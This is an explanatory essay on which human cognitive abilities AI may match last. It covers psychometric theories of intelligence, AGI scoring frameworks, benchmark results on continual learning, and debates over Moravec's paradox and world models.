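# Which human cognitive abilities AI will match last, and how their combination is tested

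## Human cognitive abilities and what it means for a machine to match them

A cognitive ability is a mental capacity, such as working memory or reasoning, that psychologists infer from how people perform on many tasks that need it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now surpass most people on some of these tasks but fail at others that people find easy. Researchers disagree about which human ability machines will match last. Some expect it to be learning from experience, while others expect it to be dealing with the physical world, mastering unfamiliar tasks, or monitoring one's own thinking and understanding other people. Still others think machines will match the separate abilities one by one and take longest to combine them.

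These positions are hard to compare unless it is clear what counts as an ability, whom the machine has to match, and what "combining" means. Psychologists have worked on what counts as an ability for more than a century, and the lists that AI researchers use today come largely from that work.

### How psychologists infer abilities from test scores

Psychologists can't observe abilities such as working memory directly, so they identify them from the correlations between test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one test tend to do well on very different ones, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. He explained it with a single hidden variable, g, for general intelligence. Such a variable typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

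An invented example shows where a percentage like that comes from. Suppose a large group of people takes two verbal tests, vocabulary and general knowledge, and two spatial tests, mental rotation and paper folding. The tests in each pair correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each verbal test correlates at 0.3 with each spatial one. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising correlations, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the differences between people as possible. Here that is the plain sum of all four scores, the general factor, which accounts for (1 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4, or 57.5%, of the total variation. The next best summary is the verbal scores minus the spatial scores, which accounts for (1 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4, or 27.5%. It separates people who are better with words from people who are better with shapes, and a psychologist would take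 it as a sign of two distinct abilities beneath the general one. The remaining 15% is specific to individual tests. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, but the reasoning is much the same.

John Carroll, an American psychologist, reanalysed more than 460 data sets in this way. In 1993 he published a model with three levels: g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual perception in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. The review *Giftedness* counts eight broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones in his model. Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn had already identified a similar set of broad abilities. Cattell divided intelligence into fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they have learned. Horn then expanded these two abilities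 to nine or ten. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) combines the two models, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

Horn and Carroll agreed less than the joint name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that Richard Woodcock, a test author, brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and that both men disliked the impression of a formal union. Horn regarded g as a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, though he conceded that nobody had proved this. McGrew therefore separates psychometric g, the largest common factor in a set of scores, from theoretical g, the still unidentified brain mechanism that would produce it. Krakauer notes that the same correlations arise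 without such a mechanism if different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small processes, or if abilities help one another to grow during development.

If a single general capacity explained every human score, a machine that acquired it would probably reach human level in nearly every ability at about the same time. If Horn was right, there is no particular reason to expect that.

Psychologists also haven't settled how many broad abilities there are. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, leading CHC researchers think the evidence supports perhaps as many as 20, and a recent version of the model shows 17, three of them unconfirmed. Critics have also called the evidence circular, because test authors used the theory to design the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests and then used data from those tests to confirm the theory. McGrew, one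 of those authors, accepts this criticism for the early years but cites a later analysis of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests.

A limitation that matters more for AI is that factor analysis relies on differences between people. Nearly every healthy adult can remember this morning's breakfast or walk round a chair, so these abilities vary little and hardly show up as factors, however difficult they are to build into a machine. A list of abilities based on factor analysis alone could therefore miss some of the things that machines do worst.

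### Two lists of abilities for machines

Two groups of researchers have turned this body of work into checklists for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely used term for a system with the breadth of human cognitive ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-authored, uses CHC theory to derive ten components, each worth 10% of a total "AGI score".

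Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, trace these components to McGrew's earlier list of 16 broad abilities. Six of the 16 have no component of their own: smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement, psychomotor ability, psychomotor speed and specialist knowledge. Among the other ten, Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and merged two kinds of mental speed. They left out the physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators.

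*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, draws on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. It lists eight basic faculties. Perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning have their everyday meanings. Generation means producing text, speech or actions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it. Executive functions include planning, suppressing a habitual response and switching between tasks. The paper also lists two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, in which a person applies several basic faculties together.

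| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues (ten components) | Burnell and colleagues (eight basic faculties, two composite) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | General knowledge | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | Parts of perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Mathematical ability | Parts of reasoning and problem solving |
| Solving new problems | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving |
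| Planning | Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Working memory | Working memory | Part of executive functions |
| Taking in and keeping new information | Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory |
| Recalling stored information | Long-term memory retrieval | Part of memory |
| Sight | Visual processing | Part of perception |
| Hearing and speech | Auditory processing | Parts of perception and generation |
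| Attention | No component of its own | Attention |
| Metacognition | No component of its own | Metacognition |
| Social understanding | Parts of knowledge, vision and reasoning | Social cognition (composite) |
| Speed | Speed | Not a faculty; a separate measure for every faculty |
| Motor skill | Absent, apart from moving a mouse pointer | Part of generation |
| Touch and smell | Absent | Mentioned, without detail |

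The lists overlap heavily but differ on several of the abilities AI may match last, most clearly motor skill. A system could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' list and be unable to pick up a cup, whereas Burnell and colleagues count control of a body or a robot as one form of generation. Burnell and colleagues also treat metacognition as a separate faculty. The closest Hendrycks and colleagues come to it is a test of whether a system makes up facts, which they place under memory retrieval.

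Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters (a self-driving car, for example, has to spot a hazard in time), but they do not treat it as a faculty because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

They also distinguish a failure of learning, where a system cannot update what it knows, from a failure of memory, where it takes in a fact and later loses it. Hendrycks and colleagues classify both as failures of storage.

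### GPT-4, GPT-5 and the jagged profile

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on their list, with a maximum of 10 points for each component. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematical ability | 4 | 10 | None |
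| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of auditory; most of visual; half of cross-modal |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | A third of fluency; all of the test for invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All of visual reasoning and scanning; parts of perception and image generation |
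| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetics, rhythm and musical judgment; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Sight and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points separating the two models, and GPT-4 scored zero on both. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13. Storage, retrieval and speed account for none, because the two models scored the same on them.

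A cognitive profile is a system's scores on each ability, reported separately and compared with human scores. Researchers call a profile jagged when some abilities are far above human level and others far below it. GPT-5 gets full marks for calculus and none for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a player has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told "right" or "wrong". This combination would be very unusual in a person, because people who score high on one ability tend to score high on others. The table understates the unevenness, since each component is capped at 10 points however far a system exceeds the educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile alongside the total, because a system that scored 90% overall and zero for storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

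Krakauer repeated Spearman's exercise with AI models in place of people. For 19 models with complete scores on five well-known tests, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in humans. The tests cover academic knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, all in text. They do not measure sight, hearing, reaction time or memory from one day to the next, where most of GPT-5's low scores are, so the models' profiles may be more jagged than this result suggests. Krakauer also points out that the order of release inflates the correlations, since later models do better than early ones at everything. When he split the models by period, using four of the tests, the factor's share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, so the drop is only a hint that models have begun to specialise.

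Nobody seems to have published scores by component for the models of 2026. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only, and in September Jolakoski and colleagues still used the GPT-5 figures to represent machine ability. The lack of newer scores is a little surprising, because the framework is a list of tasks that anyone with access to a model could grade by hand.

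DeepMind has not filled the gap. The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe hypothetical systems, and good tests did not yet exist for many of the abilities on their list. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five abilities where they thought good tests were most lacking. The GPT-5 column is therefore a record of 2025, not a reliable guide to the weak points of current systems.

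### Whom a machine has to match

A human baseline is the set of scores that a specified group of people gets, under specified conditions, on the tasks given to the machine. The word "match" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses that group.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the "well-educated adult" as their standard. They explain that a score of 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, a higher standard than the university graduate the phrase suggests. GPT-5's 57% is its share of the available points, not a percentile rank among people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival definitions of AGI, the systems tested in 2025 do not meet this standard, whatever their strengths, because it requires parity across the whole profile of abilities.

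Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma, and reporting the percentage of the sample it outperforms on each faculty. They describe two levels a system might reach, the sample's median on all ten faculties and the 99th percentile on all ten.

The choice of comparison group matters a great deal for some abilities and hardly at all for others. One of the sample questions from Hendrycks and colleagues asks for which value of k the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equals 1 (the answer is 4). A person who has mastered the list can solve it, but the median adult with upper secondary education very probably cannot. A machine could therefore pass the median in mathematics long before it reached the 99th percentile. Another of their tasks is to recall the main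 conflict in a film from last weekend. Almost every adult can do that, so the median and the 99th percentile lie close together, and a machine without lasting memory falls short of both. Where people differ widely, the choice of baseline can move the date of a match by years, so the order in which machines match human abilities may also depend on it.

Scoring above the median on all ten faculties at once is also harder than it sounds. Half the sample does so on any one faculty, but if the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so on all ten. Spearman found that such scores are correlated. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in 11. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on every faculty as matching at least half of the sample. That is right for each faculty separately, but under these assumptions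 about ten people in 11 would fail to score above the median on all ten. If the threshold were the 99th percentile, probably nobody in a sample of ordinary size would pass. Requiring all ten also means that the date when AI passes depends on the ability it matches last, however fast it progresses on the others.

### Three senses of integration

People rarely use one ability at a time, as both groups of researchers acknowledge. Combining abilities is usually called "integration", but writers use the word for three different things.

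Combining abilities can mean using several of them within one task. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of following a film, which requires the viewer to take in the pictures, understand the dialogue and keep earlier scenes in working memory at the same time. A system that handled pictures, speech and memory well in separate tests might still fail to follow the film.

Integration can also mean carrying knowledge and goals through long work, or from one task to the next. Someone who moves a water pipe in the first week of a kitchen renovation has to remember where it runs when they drill holes for shelves in the fifth, and still be working towards the same kitchen. No single step needs to be difficult. A model that follows a film perfectly may remember nothing of it the next day, so success within one task does not guarantee success over time. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, developers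 often make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long context (the material it can take in at once), but this stops working when a task builds up days or weeks of material.

Finally, integration can mean one system that covers all tasks. The same person drives to work, corrects a spreadsheet, calms an upset colleague and cooks dinner. A satellite navigator, a calculator and a translation app may each be better than their owner at one job, but none of them can do all three. A collection of separate programs could in principle reach human level on every row of both lists without any one of them being general. How tightly the parts must fit together to count as one system is partly a matter of convention. Burnell and colleagues would test a system as a whole, with its built-in tools, and they accept the awkward result that the same model can appear more intelligent when someone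 builds better software around it.

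## The case that learning from experience comes last

Several writers think continual learning will be the last human ability, or nearly the last, that machines match. Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new knowledge and skills during use, after training. Long-term memory storage is the only component on Hendrycks and colleagues' list for which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

Some proponents are more committed to this view than others. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article to which Hendrycks contributed, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) review the components where GPT-5 lost points and expect ordinary research and engineering to fix all of them except learning from experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who made the best-known version of the case, gave even odds in June 2025 that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as well as a person does. His date for AI that can do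 a small firm's taxes was four years earlier. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the least committed. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, he named continual learning as one of several things that models lack, along with intelligence and the ability to use a computer, and did not say which would come last.

### What a new employee does that a model does not

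Patel bases his argument on his own work, where he spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up interview transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, which might be acceptable from someone in their first week. But a person would learn from corrections, and the model was no better the next time. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never touched the instrument.

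He did see models improve within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it his versions, its suggestions for later paragraphs became useful. But when the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his taste.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel agrees, but thinks the reply misses the point. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and next week she will have another small task that needs its own training data. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each one.

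Patel also treats the AI companies' spending as evidence. They pay for simulated web browsers and spreadsheets in which models can practise, which he argues would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. This is weaker evidence than the dinner story, because he concedes that teaching a model a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. A company that expected continual learning soon might therefore still spend the money.

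### Weights and context

A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training to improve the model's predictions. The developer normally freezes them before release. Anything the model receives in use, including a user's corrections, goes into its context. The model can use this material immediately, which researchers call in-context learning, but doing so does not change the weights. A new session starts with the same weights and an empty context.

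Karpathy calls what a model keeps from training a "hazy recollection" and compares its context to working memory. Patel quantified the difference for a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That comes to about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. When the same model reads a token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. This comparison of storage space exaggerates the difference in what the model learns, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. Still, it helps explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

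People seem to be able to move material from one kind of memory to the other, but language models have no phase in which this happens. In Karpathy's rough analogy, a person fills up a context during the day, and the brain distils some of it into its weights during sleep.

### Why developers don't simply keep training

The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the model is in use, but new training can erase old learning, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the finding to 1989 experiments on small neural networks.

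A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how it happens. Both start at zero. In the first lesson the model outputs a + b and the right answer is 2, so training raises both weights equally until each is 1. In the second lesson the model outputs a alone and the right answer is 0, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 1. The model now gets the second lesson right but answers 1 instead of 2 on the first. Setting a to 0 and b to 2 would give the right answer on both, but training on the second lesson alone doesn't find that solution, because its errors give no information about the first lesson.

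Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, finds weights that work for both old and new tasks, but the developer has to keep the old examples and pay to process them again. Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or train the updated model to reproduce its former answers. A developer can also freeze the original weights and add new ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter for learning from experience, and Karpathy imagines one for each user. The adapter keeps a large table of weights fixed and adds the product of two much thinner tables to it. Training changes only the thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But a second lesson can still overwrite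 the first inside the adapter, and someone has to turn a week of ordinary work into training examples. Patel's human editors improved by noticing small things for themselves, without anyone designing exercises for them.

### Retrieval stores and written notes

Most products avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and keeping memories outside the model. A retrieval store holds past conversations and documents, searches them for passages that resemble the current request, and adds those passages to the context. It keeps the exact wording, and adding one record doesn't damage another. But it helps only when the search finds the right passage, and a complaint about the tone of one email may share no words with the next email that needs the same correction. A record of how somebody did a job is also different from the skill of doing it.

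A model can also write notes to use later, which frees room in the context but loses whatever the notes leave out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, summarises long sessions this way. Patel found that it often undid improvements he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reasons for them. He expects such losses to be worse outside programming, where people write down less of what they know.

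### What the memory-storage tests ask

Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory storage into three subtests.

| Subtest | Points | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory: linking things that were unrelated | 4 | Name a face seen 48 hours earlier; apply a user's style rules a week later without a reminder |
| Meaningful memory: keeping the gist | 3 | Answer questions about the plot of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours |
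| Verbatim memory: exact reproduction | 3 | Repeat a phone number or redraw a circuit diagram after 48 hours |

The delays are measured in "experiences", so a system could go through 48 hours' worth of material in less time. The recall questions must come in a new session, with external tools switched off. A model with frozen weights retains nothing from the first session, so it can only guess. This is why GPT-5 scored zero on all three subtests, and why a model that was much better at reasoning would have too.

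The result also depends on the rule about tools, which gives internet search as its example and leaves open whether notes that a product keeps about its users count as a tool. A system that saved the phone number to a file and read it back would be doing what many people do. Burnell and colleagues would presumably give it credit, because they would test a system together with its built-in tools.

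Some of the tasks are hard for people too. One requires recalling at least 90% of a set of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours, with almost no wrong additions. Most adults who saw 20 words once would probably fail it. A machine that passed every verbatim task would therefore be well above the average person on that subtest.

More important for Patel's argument, the subtests mainly test recall. Only two of the ten points are for applying what the system has been taught, one for a user's preferences and one for a procedure, and none are for improving with practice. Henning, in the blog post *Continual Learning*, distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them, which means generalising from them and adapting to new circumstances. A system that only stored and retrieved notes could earn most of the ten points and still be no better than the five-out-of-ten editor Patel describes.

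### Whether long contexts and search disguise the gap

When an AI system uses a strength to cover a weakness, Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion". Their main example is using long context in place of long-term memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the mechanism by which a model picks out what is relevant, and fails over weeks of work. They also think search tools hide two further weaknesses. Models don't reliably recall facts that are in their weights, and they have no private record of their own experience that they can update.

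Henning's example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week is vivid but not very good, because a simple log would solve the problem. A log would help less if the robot had to learn how much water each plant needs by seeing which ones wilted over a season. Whether a workaround closes the gap or disguises it therefore depends on the task. When a task needs only a record, calling the workaround a disguise seems unfair, because people rely on diaries and filing cabinets too, and nobody concludes that they can't remember.

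Khoja and Hiscott accept that the gap is real but think a single advance will close it. They sort advances into three sizes: routine engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and shifts on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They put continual learning in the middle category. Their evidence is that the large companies are working on it and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says existing ideas are close. In the remark they quote, he suggests training models specifically to learn from their context, and perhaps updating the weights during a session. A method that already worked on a small scale would have been more persuasive evidence. Henning disagrees, arguing from the same zeros that nobody can forecast an ability that shows no measurable progress.

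Patel expects continual learning to develop gradually rather than through a single breakthrough. He compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, also expects gradual steps, but much faster ones. In a comment on Patel's June essay, the co-author describes companies retraining their models on data from real jobs every week and eventually every day, until automated AI researchers find a better method. Patel later answered that a system without a child's ability to learn is unlikely to discover the learning method that human researchers have failed to find for decades.

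Other critics doubt that continual learning is a separate ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that it doesn't seem distinct to him, and that the difference is in sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets from each example. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's June essay, largely agrees. He thinks people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that training by reward could do the same for a model if models were better at judging their own work and learned more from each attempt. He calls both gaps differences of degree and thinks building on in-context learning may well be the better route.

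Greenblatt's reply is consistent with learning coming late, because he expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning efficiently on the job. He thinks companies can make up for slow learning by using huge amounts of computing and by sharing what one copy learns with all the others. If he is right, AI could overtake people at most work while still learning more slowly than they do.

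### What the benchmarks of 2026 found

If a long context and an external memory were enough, systems that have them should improve as they work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences of related problems in six fields, including programming, disease forecasting and poker. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by working through the problems. In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews, using tables with obscure names and with some prices in cents and others in dollars. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. Halfway through, the tables change, so part of what it has learned becomes wrong.

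A strong model could do well on such a test without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run every system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on each problem, and report the gain:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

A system that scored 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, would have gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. That is roughly what the best system achieved. The table shows results for two of the five models tested, with 95% confidence intervals where reported.

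| Model | Form of memory | Gain (%) | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in the context | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with automatic summaries | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad the model edits | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a retrieval store | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in the context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
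| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with automatic summaries | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad the model edits | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

All of these systems learned something with frozen weights, so the zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' list poorly describes a model with a memory attached. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats purpose-built memory. Their figures support this for the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 matched the full history on both gain and cost. These gains are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65% on sales forecasting, while the best system overall gained almost nothing on poker, programming or disease studies.

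A more capable model was not necessarily a better learner. Claude Opus 4.7, the larger and newer of the two Claude models, gained 19.5% with its whole history in context, against Sonnet's 25.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so Opus may not be worse, but there is no sign here that continual learning improves automatically with general ability.

The systems failed in two ways that longer contexts would not fix. Asawa and colleagues separately measured how much of the gain survived when the environment changed. GPT-5.4 with its full history retained almost none of it, although the earlier material was normally still in its context. Systems also kept early conclusions even after feedback showed that those conclusions were wrong. Both failures look more like the poor use of evidence that Mowshowitz and Greenblatt have in mind.

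The test doesn't settle the argument about long work, because its sequences run to tens of problems, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect large contexts to fail over days or weeks. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that updates its weights, so their results can't show whether an adapter would do better, which is the comparison that matters most for Khoja and Hiscott's prediction.

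*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, is closer to an actual job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The model's weights stay frozen, so anything the system keeps is in its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Showing systems their mistakes and letting them try once more raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

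These numbers are weaker evidence about learning than they look. Suppose a system learned nothing from one level to the next and had the same 74.7% chance of passing each level it reached. It would finish all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks (0.747⁵). Because a failure also forfeits the levels above it, the system would pass about 45% of all levels, close to the actual 47.7%. Later levels could be harder, so the best system may well have learned something that offset the added difficulty. But the two percentages would look much the same if it hadn't. The extra attempt mostly shows that systems can correct their work when someone points out the mistakes. Running each level with and without memory would separate the two explanations. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes this comparison using five sequences of 100 tasks in which an agent can save and revise its own skills.

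Patel's claim is about people, but neither set of headline results includes a human score. Asawa and colleagues had experts confirm that their tasks were realistic and that there was something to learn, but the 25% gain is measured against the same system without memory and a theoretical maximum. A new analyst would surely stop guessing at column names after a few questions about the database. It is much less clear how well the same analyst would do on the disease studies, where every system failed because of misleading correlations. Until people take the same tests, the 25% gain can't show how far machines are behind them.

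## The case that seeing and acting in the physical world comes last

Children see and walk years before they learn algebra, but machines have mostly gained these abilities in the reverse order. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, and it is the usual starting point for the view that machines will match people last at seeing, moving and handling things.

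### Why an old skill might be hard to copy

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He estimated that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing that it feels effortless. He thought reasoning was not especially difficult in itself, but felt hard because people are new to it.

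He also thought early researchers had far too little computing power. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said the founders of AI had tried to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. Computers on that scale are now common. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly what one H100, a widely used AI chip, can do. A lack of raw speed therefore probably doesn't explain any difficulty machines still have with sight and movement.

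Erdil thinks the brain has better learning methods for these tasks. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. DNA therefore can't specify the contents of an adult brain. It can specify only the brain's layout, some instincts and the way it learns, and each child has to learn the rest. On this account, evolution most improved the learning methods behind skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival, such as sight and movement. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it brings little advantage when nobody else is, so evolution improved it less.

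Erdil also argues that people misjudge difficulty because they call a task easy when almost everyone does it about equally well. He adds that evolution has made people nearly equal at the skills it has refined most. As a rough guide, he suggests comparing typical and top performers who have had equal training. The wider the gap between them, the sooner machines should take over the task.

But this rule also applies to abilities other than seeing and acting in the physical world. Adults differ little in everyday memory too, so GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is unsurprising by Erdil's measure.

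### Where the predicted order has held

Part of the predicted order has proved correct. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software didn't match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Chatbots spoke fluent English before any robot could run a household. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and 4 out of 10 for visual processing.

The cat photographs are also a problem for the theory, because animals have recognised objects for hundreds of millions of years, yet machines learned to do it well years before language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hearing is ancient too, and Khoja and Hiscott say models have tended to learn audio skills more easily than visual ones.

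Erdil can reply that machines also do well where they can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime, and the internet is full of labelled photographs. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can cite plentiful data whenever machines match an old skill early and scarce data whenever they match a new one late. Erdil's list of jobs is more useful because he committed to it in December 2024. He expected AI to automate software engineering, the abstract parts of research, and much digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

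The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it comes from researchers choosing tasks they find interesting. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, knowing that people find a task easy doesn't help predict whether machines will. Suppose researchers then ignore the tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Every remaining task that people find easy is hard for machines, so the paradox appears to hold.

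This is a good objection to the paradox as a claim about all tasks, but it matters less to the question of which human ability AI will match last. That question excludes tasks most people can't do, such as predicting share prices, and tasks machines already do well. It concerns the order in which machines will match people at the remaining tasks. Narayanan includes playing soccer among these, but he also thinks open-ended reasoning in law and science remains unsolved, because it needs common sense and often lacks quick, reliable feedback. If he is right, AI won't necessarily match people at scientific research before it matches them at plumbing.

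He is also wary of predicting that robotics will stay hard. Researchers used computer vision to illustrate the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

### What LeCun thinks text cannot teach

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, makes a case that doesn't depend on evolution. He thinks text alone does not teach how the physical world behaves. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he said no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and concluded that understanding language "turns out to be easy" while understanding the real world does not. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, has a similar view and calls "spatial intelligence" the next frontier of AI, according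 to CNIL's *From language models to world models*.

LeCun thinks AI lacks a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition of one as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Such a system can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal. A person does this when deciding whether to cross the road now or wait for the next car to pass.

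His evidence that language models lack this includes a question about whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because it's so close, although the car has to be there too. One question is weak evidence, since a developer can easily train a model to get it right. A better test would use hundreds of new situations with the same kind of hidden physical requirement.

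LeCun's other argument is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight alone as all the public text on the internet contains. That text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* puts the child's waking life at about 16,000 hours, so LeCun's figure works out to roughly 1.7 megabytes of visual data a second.

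Counting bytes probably makes this argument look stronger than it is. One second of video of a quiet room looks much like the next, so a byte of video usually contains far less new information than a byte of text. LeCun regards the repetition as useful because it helps a learner find regularities. Blind children pose a harder problem for the argument. LeCun says touch does for them what sight does for others, and if so, the kind of experience may matter more than the amount.

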